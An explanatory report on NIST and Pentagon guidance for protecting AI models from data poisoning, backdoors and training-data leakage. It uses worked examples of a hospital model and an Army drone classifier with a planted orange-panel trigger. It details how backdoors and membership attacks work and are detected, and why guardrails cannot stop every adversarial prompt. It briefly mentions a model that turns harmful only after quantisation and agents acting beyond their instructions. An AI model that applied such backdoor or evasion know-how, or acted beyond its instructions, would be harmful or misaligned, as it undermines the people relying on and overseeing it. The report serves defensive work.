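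The Cyber AI Profile is broader, and Megas and colleagues divide it into protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first area covers the hospital's model as a possible target. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that each table covers one function of the Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond or Recover) and gives every goal notes on AI and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each of the three areas. One goal is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data. A hospital that already plans its security around the framework could therefore add the records used to train its model to the existing plan instead of starting a separate AI programme.

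The overlays should be more concrete, because SP 800-53 consists of controls that an auditor can check. One calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, and another for records of provenance. NIST's 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five situations: using generative assistants, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The predictive AI overlay fits the readmission model. Until NIST completes it, the hospital has to work out how controls written for ordinary files and programs apply to training data and model parameters.

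### How to measure leakage

For privacy, the generative AI profile recommends red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Suggested tests include membership inference, model extraction and attempts to make the model output its training data. The profile also recommends that developers verify that they have removed duplicates from the training data.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend such tests even for models trained with differential privacy, on which NIST has separate guidelines. They point out that organisations often choose a large *ε*. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes e^*ε* about 330 million. The formal limit on membership inference then rules out practically nothing. Vassilev and colleagues mention two free tools that implement membership attacks, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter.

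Suppose the hospital has 20,000 suitable records. It trains a test version of the model on 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and sets the rest aside. It then runs an attack and sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 10 of the 10,000 records left out, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the attack also flags 300 of the records used in training, the true-positive rate is 3%.

The hospital should repeat the count for the patients whom a privacy breach would harm most, because the overall figure of 3% can hide a higher rate among them. If 200 of the training records came from the addiction clinic and the attack flagged 40 of those, the rate for that clinic would be 20%.

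### What Dioptra can measure

Dioptra is free NIST software for attacking a model under controlled conditions and measuring the damage. NIST announced its public release in July 2024 and presents it as a tool for the framework's Measure function. The user combines components for the data, the training method, the attack, the defence and the measurements. Dioptra then runs the experiment and records the settings and results so that others can repeat it. Developers can use it to test their own models, and buyers to check a supplier's claims.

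To test the readmission model against the billing-code backdoor, the hospital could add 0, 10, 50, 100 or 500 false records to a copy of its data. It could train on each version with and without a filter for suspicious records, three times each to allow for chance. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 training runs. For each run, it would measure:

- accuracy on genuine records
- how far the disused code lowers the forecasts for other patients
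- how many false records the filter removed, and how many genuine ones it removed by mistake

The results would show roughly how many false records an attacker needs, and whether the filter raises that number enough to be worth the lost data. The hospital could also test leakage by running a membership attack on models trained with different amounts of noise.

An experiment like this tests only the attacks included in it. Even if the filter stops the billing-code backdoor, an attacker may still succeed with a rare combination of ordinary diagnoses. The hospital also cannot use Dioptra to prove that a downloaded language model is free of backdoors, because it would have to guess the trigger. Repeated training is affordable for a small predictive model, but hardly anyone could afford to pre-train a large language model 30 times.

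### What to decide before release

Under the Manage function, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether deployment should go ahead. It should also document the risks that remain and any that it could not measure. For the hospital, the unmeasured risks would include backdoors with triggers it did not test.

The decision usually involves a trade-off. Vassilev and colleagues suggest comparing versions of a system by Pareto optimality, which means discarding any version that another one beats on at least one measure without being worse on the rest. Suppose the hospital has three versions of its model:

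| Version | Accuracy | True-positive rate of the membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary training | 84% | 3% |
| B: training with noise | 82% | 0.5% |
| C: fewer details in each record | 81% | 1% |

The hospital can discard C, because B is more accurate and leaks less. No calculation can settle whether A's two extra percentage points of accuracy matter more than its extra leakage, so the hospital has to use its judgement to choose between A and B. A hospital whose training data includes many addiction patients might choose B, or keep A and stop other clinics from querying it.

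The hospital also needs to test the version it will deploy. Developers often shrink a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, a process called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful after quantisation. A supplier could exploit this to get a harmful model past a buyer's tests.

NIST suggests treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm from a bad output. This helps even if every test fails to find a backdoor. At the hospital, an attacker could still corrupt a forecast, but a low forecast alone would never be enough to cancel a follow-up call to a patient with a dangerous condition.

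### What to do when something goes wrong

NIST has said less about responding to a poisoned model than about preventing one. On 14 May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST's report on the workshop highlights the need for detailed records of models, data sources and suppliers, and for contracts that specify when a supplier must report an incident. An AI system may also give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard for investigators to reproduce.

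According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, and to cover incidents involving training data, models and the supply chain. It may also extend its advice on log-keeping to events in a model's life cycle and to provenance. For the hospital, such logs could show which version of the model made a forecast and which clinic's records went into that version.

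### What NIST leaves open

Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends heavily on the application. This is reasonable, since a leak that would hardly matter from a model of coffee sales could ruin a patient's career if it came from a medical model. But it means two hospitals can follow the same advice, measure the same level of risk, and reach opposite decisions. An organisation that claims to follow NIST's guidance is therefore describing its process, rather than promising a particular level of protection.

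The decision is harder still because the evidence about defences is weak. Researchers test defences under different assumptions and with different methods, so the results are often not comparable. Vassilev and colleagues find some work on common benchmarks promising but think more is needed. The benchmarks and tools they name for generative systems mostly test for harmful answers and prompt injection, with some attention to privacy and unlearning, but none specifically tests for poisoned training data.

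NIST also wants researchers to try to break their own defences before publishing them, because many defences that looked strong soon failed. In work on evasion, Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 other defences with attacks designed for each one. Reliable evaluation should also measure accuracy, robustness and privacy together, since a defence may improve one while weakening another. Evaluating defences this way takes more time and resources, which helps explain why researchers rarely do it.

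Some limits are theoretical. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Another result shows that if a language model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that only makes a bad behaviour rarer therefore leaves some prompt that can still trigger it. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software behaves as intended, could give stronger assurance, but it is expensive even for conventional software and does not yet scale to large models.

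Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing worthwhile, because it can close off many attacks and make the rest too much effort for most attackers. They add that organisations may need measures beyond testing if they rely on a model for high-stakes decisions.

### The proof behind continuous monitoring

In June 2026, NIST cited a new mathematical proof as grounds for giving up "one and done" security. The proof, from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. NIST concludes in its release that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

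The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a fixed checker that verifies proofs, and a large number *n*. For a prompt *x* that the organisation's policy forbids, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*".
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length *n* or less. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
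3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program consists of fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes very little space to write down. If *n* is a million, it takes 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is much shorter than *n*.
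5. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt.

A second version covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length.

The proof shows that no fixed checker can establish every fact about forbidden prompts. It does not by itself show that a forbidden prompt will get past the guardrails, because a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the length of programs. For example, a filter that rejected every prompt would stop every attack, although nobody could use the system. The proof therefore supports NIST's conclusion less strongly than the release suggests, and the record of broken defences is better evidence for it.

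The proof also concerns prompts rather than training data. Vassilev counts cleaning training data as a kind of guardrail, but the theorems do not show that poisoned records will get through it.

NIST's practical advice is that red teams should keep looking for new attacks, developers should update the guardrails in response to each one, and organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. NIST describes the aim as making new exploits require more resources than attackers have. A hospital could apply the same approach to poisoning by repeating its backdoor tests after each retraining and keeping an earlier version of the model that it can restore within minutes.

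### Criticism and replies

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST's advice for leaving victims exposed. It is also unclear whether the practices apply to backdoors. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident by the agent's "uninstructed" actions, which excludes anything an operator or attacker told it to do. An action set off by an attacker's hidden trigger would probably not count.

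The definition suits its purpose, because the agencies wanted to address agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement. They can also point to NIST's update of SP 800-61, which would cover attacks on models and training data but is still only planned. The distinction is also hard to apply during an incident, because an agent that downloads a strange program looks the same whether it is following a hidden trigger or acting on its own. Responders have to contain it before they can find out which document applies.

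Madhavan and colleagues make a broader criticism in their gap analysis, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). They audited the AI Risk Management Framework, a British framework and a European one, and identified 136 concerns across the three. By their count, NIST's framework failed to address 69% of the risks they identified, partly because it gives too little guidance on implementation.

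The percentage depends on what the auditors chose to count as a risk, and it does not measure how many real attacks would succeed. The framework is also deliberately general, and NIST puts technical detail into companion documents such as the taxonomy and SP 800-218A. These companions cover poisoning and privacy, but they do less to answer the complaint about implementation. The overlays are meant to give organisations specific controls, and NIST was still developing them nearly three years after publishing the framework.

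### When voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST has no regulatory powers. Betancourt (2026) points out in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* that the Cyber AI Profile is voluntary for most organisations, although customers, investors and regulators tend to see those that follow such guidance as more secure. By contrast, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

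NIST's documents can still become legally binding when others adopt them. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, which federal contractors must implement under US procurement rules. If NIST completes the AI overlays, agencies could write them into contracts in the same way.

Courts may also give the guidance some weight. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Cyber AI Profile could become an informal benchmark for regulators and people who sue over poor security. If a clinic's staff used the model to discover that a former patient was treated for addiction, and he sued the hospital, his lawyers could ask why it never ran the membership tests that NIST recommends. The hospital would not have broken any NIST rule, but it would have to explain why its precautions were reasonable without those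 tests.

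## What do defence departments ask for?

A hospital can deploy its readmission model without following any of NIST's advice on poisoning or privacy. At the Pentagon, a senior official must authorise every computer system, including those that contain AI, before the department uses it. But each project team largely decides which AI-specific checks to run, and the department's advice on those checks is spread over two toolkits, a security guide and several testing programmes. In December 2025, Congress ordered the department to write firmer rules, some of them for contractors.

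### The Responsible AI Toolkit and its generative version

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office, released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The office called this version a "minimum viable product", meaning it was just complete enough to use. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists its main sources as worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, NIST's AI risk framework and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethical design.

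Use of the toolkit is voluntary, and a project team works through it in stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it in use. At each stage, the team answers questions, chooses tools from a catalogue and logs the concerns it finds, so that others can later see what it knew and did.

The CDAO added a version for generative AI on 11 December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) explains that this version keeps the structure and much of the content of the original, with new or modified questions and 33 more tools. The new version also has a screening guide to help teams decide whether generative AI suits a task. A unit that only needs to sort photographs might choose a predictive model instead, avoiding the risk of a chatbot reproducing its training data.

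Both toolkits cover far more than security, and for poisoning and leakage they rely on the department's cybersecurity rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) notes that the original toolkit and related memos "acknowledge the need to integrate with and adhere to cybersecurity policy". A completed toolkit assessment can therefore show who supplied the data and who is responsible for it, but it does not prove that anyone searched the model for a backdoor or tested it with a membership attack.

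The toolkit's name has since changed from "Responsible AI Toolkit", the website heading above CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, to "Reliable AI Toolkit", the heading above CDAO's *Privacy and Security*. The text below the new heading still uses the abbreviation RAI, which fits both names.

The department does not seem to have announced the withdrawal of either toolkit. In May 2026, National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* still listed the CDAO's responsible-AI frameworks among the policies shaping contract requirements. ExecutiveGov reported that when the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office that November, the department said existing programmes would continue.

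It is less clear who maintains the toolkits. The CDAO promised in 2024 to update the generative version regularly, but in August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under its research and engineering chief (CDAO, 2025). The office also abolished its technology directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. An official told MeriTalk that this would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff.

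### Fitting AI into the department's security process

The tailoring guide, dated 14 July 2025, deals with security more directly. It adapts the department's Risk Management Framework, an older process for all computer systems that is separate from NIST's *AI* Risk Management Framework. Under the older process, a team works out how much harm a failure would cause, selects security controls, tests them, and submits the evidence to an authorising official, who decides whether the department may use the system.

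The guide creates no new policy. Teams must have their systems assessed and authorised, and must select controls from a catalogue for national-security systems based on NIST's. But they may choose which of the guide's AI priorities are appropriate and feasible, and each part of the department sets its own tolerance for risk. If a team departs from the standard controls, it must document this in the system's security plan and track any risk that results.

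The guidance covers systems that the department runs and systems that contractors run on its behalf. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in use, but the department wants teams to apply it at their annual reviews and when they update a system.

Among the threats that come with buying AI, the Department of Defense lists poisoned datasets, compromised commercial products and vulnerable suppliers. Its advice is to write security standards into contracts and to obtain documents on the origin and reliability of the data. Teams should also draft a data security plan before they buy anything. The guide names several controls as examples for models and their data:

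| Control | What it involves | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | Integrity checks on software and models | Reveals changes to a dataset or model after someone recorded its hash |
| SA-11(1) | Code review | May find malicious training code |
| SR-8 | Agreements that suppliers will report a compromise | Warns the buyer of a break-in at the contractor |
| AU-6 | Review of audit records | Helps trace who changed the training data |
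| SI-4 | System monitoring | May reveal someone sending thousands of queries to copy the model |

The guide also mentions attacks that infer "training data membership". It lists them among the threats to the computers on which teams develop models, although an attacker can also run them against a model in use. The controls it recommends here include access limits and encryption of stored data. These reduce the number of people who can query or steal the model, but the model's answers still reveal as much as before to anyone with access.

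The team assesses a model and adds the results to the evidence for authorising the system that hosts it, whether that is a server on a base or a commercial cloud. The model does not normally get its own authorisation. The evidence should include a list of software components and the team's test results.

If a scan of the host system or its applications finds a flaw rated "high" or "critical", the team has to fix it and test the model again, in case the fix has affected the model. If the team cannot fix the flaw before deployment, the authorising official can refuse to approve the system or approve it with a written justification and a plan for dealing with the risk. These scans look for known software flaws, so they would not detect a backdoor in a model's parameters.

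The department also suggests that teams keep approved models in a secure catalogue, where others can find and fine-tune them for new tasks. This saves work, and one thorough test can benefit many users. But a backdoor that the test missed would reach the same users and could survive their fine-tuning.

Generative AI puts particular strain on the authorisation process. In 2023, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study how it could use generative AI. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* concludes that the technology's security problems change faster than the department's older authorisation rules. The task force recommended updating the rules, granting provisional approvals, and making faster decisions that the whole department would accept. Searching for hidden triggers takes time, so a team under pressure to deploy quickly may be tempted to rely on the standard software scans.

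### Tools for testing models

The department has funded software that can run many of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. Much of it comes from GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research. GARD supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library that IBM had started. The library is the most useful of these tools for testing training data and privacy, because it includes:

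- poisoning attacks, including backdoors, feature collision and gradient alignment
- poisoning defences, including Activation Clustering, spectral signatures, RONI and Neural Cleanse
- membership inference, including attacks with shadow models
- attribute inference and model extraction

Armory, a second product of GARD, runs attacks and defences under fixed conditions so that researchers can compare the results. Its ready-made poisoning experiments let a user vary the share of poisoned images and see how well a defence works. Like NIST's Dioptra, Armory tests only the attacks its user selects.

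The CDAO built a separate set of tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), mainly for models that classify images or find objects in them. One component extends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox but concentrates on evasion rather than poisoning. Another checks datasets for duplicates, outliers and drift. A reviewer looking for poisoned data could sensibly start with any batch of odd or repeated images it finds, although it was not designed to detect poisoning.

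| Tool | Poisoning | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attacks and defences | Several attacks |
| Armory | Ready-made experiments | Not a main purpose |
| JATIC | Indirect help from checks on datasets | Not a main purpose |

GARD gave the department better tools but not a general defence. DARPA followed it with SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), because researchers had demonstrated most attacks only in laboratories and nobody knew how well they would work against military systems in the field. SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks such systems under realistic conditions. Its scope includes data poisoning, physical patches that fool a classifier, and model theft. Among government programmes, TrojAI still provides the best public measurements of how well backdoors can be found.

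Project teams can also get AI scanning tools from a catalogue that the Pentagon's research and engineering office maintains. The Department of Defense tells system owners to use these tools in addition to ordinary scans of the host system.

### An aerial-image classifier, from delivery to approval

Suppose the US Army buys a classifier that sorts vehicles in drone photographs into lorries, buses and missile launchers. The contractor trained it on 40,000 labelled photographs. The Army's own drones took 30,000 of them, and the contractor bought the other 10,000 from a commercial supplier. An attacker working for that supplier has poisoned 200 pictures of launchers (0.5% of the training data) by adding a small orange panel to each roof and labelling the pictures "lorry". The attacker's country plans to fix such panels to its real launchers in wartime.

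The Army's project team first decides how serious a failure would be. People could die if the model mistakes a launcher for a lorry, so the team gives integrity the highest priority. It then asks the contractor for the training images, their hashes and signatures, and a record of who supplied each batch. If the contract does not entitle the Army to the images, the contractor can refuse, and the team will have to test the model without them. The table shows what each check would find.

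| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures on the photographs | Everything matches, because the supplier signed the files after the attacker had edited them |
| Record of sources | No sign of poison, but 10,000 pictures came from outside the Army and deserve closer attention |
| Component list, code review and vulnerability scan | Nothing, because the contractor's software is sound |
| Accuracy on 1,000 new photographs of launchers | The classifier recognises 940, and none of these launchers has an orange panel |
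| Activation Clustering on the training images | Among 8,000 pictures labelled "lorry", the 200 poisoned ones form a small group of their own |
| Search for a small patch that changes the classifier's answer | A patch covering 1% of the picture turns a launcher into a lorry, while other classes need about 15% |

The first four checks are more conventional, and a team that ran only those would find nothing wrong with the classifier. Activation Clustering and the patch search come from research on backdoors, and the team has to decide to run them. Both succeed here, helped by the attacker's false labels and fixed trigger, but neither is reliable against subtler backdoors.

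The Department of Defense also recommends testing AI under conditions that resemble real operations. The team could fly a drone over the Army's own launchers after soldiers had covered them with nets, paint and assorted objects. That would show how well the classifier works against ordinary camouflage, and it might trigger the backdoor if someone happened to use an orange panel.

The classifier could also leak information about its training data. The commercial supplier sells the same photographs to other customers, so a foreign intelligence service could buy its whole catalogue. If the service recovered a crashed drone and copied the classifier, it could use membership inference to find out which photographs the contractor had used to train it, and so perhaps which sites interested the US Army.

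To measure this risk, the team runs an attack on the 10,000 purchased photographs and on 10,000 others from the catalogue that the contractor did not use. Suppose the attack flags 250 of the first group and 10 of the second, a true-positive rate of 2.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the catalogue holds a million photographs, the foreign service would get:

- 2.5% of the 10,000 training photographs: 250 correct flags
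- 0.1% of the 990,000 others: 990 false flags

Only about 20% of the flagged photographs would have been in the training data. A flag is therefore weak evidence about any one photograph, but several flagged photographs of the same remote airfield would be stronger evidence. The 30,000 drone photographs are safer from this attack because the foreign service would need copies of them before it could test them.

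The team adds all these results to the evidence for the system that will host the classifier. The authorising official could refuse approval or send the classifier back for the contractor to remove the 200 pictures and retrain it. Since the record of sources shows that all the poisoned pictures came from one supplier, a cautious official might insist on removing everything that supplier sent. The new classifier might then recognise 910 of the 1,000 test launchers instead of 940, and the official would have to decide whether removing all the supplier's pictures justified the loss of accuracy.

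The official's third choice is to approve the classifier on condition that an analyst checks every vehicle it calls a lorry. This would also protect against triggers that nobody has found, but it would use up much of the time the classifier was supposed to save. The team has to repeat the tests after each retraining, whichever version the official approves.

### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence policy bill, became law on 18 December 2025, and two of its sections deal with the security of the Pentagon's AI systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a security policy for the whole department, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that will also apply to contractors.

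| Requirement | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy for all the department's AI | 1512 | 180 days after the act became law (16 June 2026) |
| Report to the armed services committees on current practice and its gaps | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Security framework for AI that the department acquires | 1513 | None given |
| Change to procurement rules so that contractors must follow the framework | 1513 | None given |
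| Progress report on the framework and procurement rules | 1513 | 180 days after the act became law (16 June 2026) |

All three deadlines have passed, but it is unclear whether the department met them. The act does not require it to publish the two reports, so the lack of published reports does not show that it missed a deadline.

The policy under Section 1512 must deal with model tampering, data leakage, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, among other threats. Data poisoning is not listed by name. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* includes it under this section, but in the act itself the term appears in Section 1513, as a supply-chain risk. The department could still treat poisoning as a supply-chain attack under its new policy. Neither section mentions membership inference, although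 "data leakage" in Section 1512 and "unintended exposure" of data in Section 1513 are broad enough to include it.

Section 1513 would apply to much of a contractor's work, because it covers any AI system that the department acquires, along with its source code, parameters and the data used to develop it. For the aerial-image classifier, that would include the 10,000 photographs from the commercial supplier. The most capable systems would face the strictest requirements, which should give them protection similar to that of national-security systems.

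Congress also told the department to weigh these benefits against how much the rules would slow AI development, and to tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does. A company that only stores a finished model would have fewer duties than the one that trained it. The same clause gives companies grounds to argue that an expensive test, such as training many shadow models, should not be compulsory.

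A third provision, Section 1533, sets up a team from across the department to write a standard method for assessing models, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for some of the act's AI provisions, expects the procurement requirements to encourage suppliers to protect their products against poisoning and theft.

### Which rules bind contractors

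Section 1513 binds contractors only once the department has written the framework and then amended its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or taken some similar step. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* predicts that the framework will become part of both DFARS and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking that defence contractors protect government information. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible.

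On 13 July 2026, the department suspended that scheme's next phase, which would have brought more assessments by outside firms and government inspectors. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department wanted to speed up purchasing and reduce the burden on small businesses, and that a 60-day review of the scheme was to follow. For now, new contracts may require only self-assessments from contractors. Unless the department restores outside assessments, AI rules built on this scheme would rely heavily on those self-assessments.

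The security duties themselves remain in force. The clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect sensitive government information and report incidents, and the department still expects them to follow NIST's SP 800-171, a set of controls for such information. If the Army's drone photographs count as sensitive, the contractor must restrict access to them and monitor the computers that store them, which makes it harder for an outsider to steal or alter them. These measures would not have stopped the attacker at the commercial supplier, because that attacker poisoned the supplier's pictures before the contractor received them.

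The table compares these duties with the other documents that a contractor may come across.

| Document | Does it bind contractors? | Relevance to poisoning and leakage |
|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Yes, through their contracts | Protects sensitive data from theft and tampering on contractors' systems |
| CMMC | Yes, but for now only through self-assessment | Checks compliance with those protections |
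| Section 1513 framework | Not until the department changes its procurement rules | Will cover poisoned data and theft of models |
| Tailoring guide | Where a contract requires it | Names poisoning and membership inference as threats |
| Responsible AI toolkits | Where a contract requires them | Help a team record its data sources and concerns |
| Data security sheet by the NSA and its partners | No; CISA encourages contractors to review it | Advises on provenance, hashes and signatures |

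In June 2026, the council that writes procurement rules for the whole US government proposed extending similar duties to contractors of civilian agencies. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* explains that these contractors would have to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery and pass the requirements on to subcontractors that receive the sensitive information. The proposal would make the theft of a training set more likely to be disclosed, but the 72-hour period would not begin for a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

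The Pentagon has moved faster on the political content of language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the template contract terms it has issued to implement the Trump administration's policy of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model's output may break these principles. Depending on the risk, procurement officials may also ask how the supplier trained the model and what safeguards it has. These questions are meant to check for bias, but the answers could also help a security team judge where poisoned data might have entered. The terms are for language models, so they would be of little use to the team buying the image classifier.

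Contractors can also face legal trouble for what they tell the government about their data. Contracting officers increasingly ask what data a model will learn from, how the contractor will protect it and what happens when the model changes after the award. The National Law Review warns that a company that misrepresents the origin or quality of its training data risks a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. If the contractor had told the Army that all 40,000 photographs came from military drones, it could face such a claim even if it did not know about the poison. Contractors therefore have a reason to keep good provenance records before any AI-specific rule requires them.

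### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on a single internal directive, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. The directive covers ethics, law and safety as well as security, over the whole life of a system, and it requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their part of the ministry. The ministry's own teams must follow it, and contractors must follow its requirements when the ministry writes them into their contracts, much as in the United States.

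A British team would have a clearer duty to show that someone senior had accepted the image classifier's risks. The American guide does more to link specific threats to specific security controls. But neither approach sets a maximum success rate for a backdoor or a membership attack, so in both countries the official who approves the system must decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What happens in practice

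There is little public evidence on whether project teams follow this guidance. The Pentagon's inspector general examined an earlier stage of the work and concluded that the department's components and contractors "must implement security controls around artificial intelligence", according to the headline of PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards*. The CDAO absorbed JAIC, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2022, so the finding is older than the toolkits, the tailoring guide and the 2025 act. No later audit seems to have tested whether teams that use them look for poisoned data or measure leakage.

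GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development* reports that Darek Kitlinski, a technology chief in the Air Force's personnel branch, told a conference that the service was building a "golden record" of training data. The Air Force would keep this central copy apart from other training data and monitor it, so that nobody could poison or change it unnoticed. But if the Army's poisoned photographs had been added to such a record, the same protections would have preserved them, and every model trained on the record could have learned the same backdoor.

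At the same event, Captain Daniel Rogers of the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime, described a leak that involved no attacker. Staff had uploaded "terabytes" of data to the commercial version of ChatGPT to speed up their work, because the Coast Guard had not given them a tool of its own. The data could resurface in a model's output only if OpenAI used it for training, which Rogers did not address. Access controls and signed datasets do not stop staff from copying the data out themselves. Rogers warned that staff would keep taking such shortcuts unless the Coast Guard built security into its whole infrastructure, including its people and processes.
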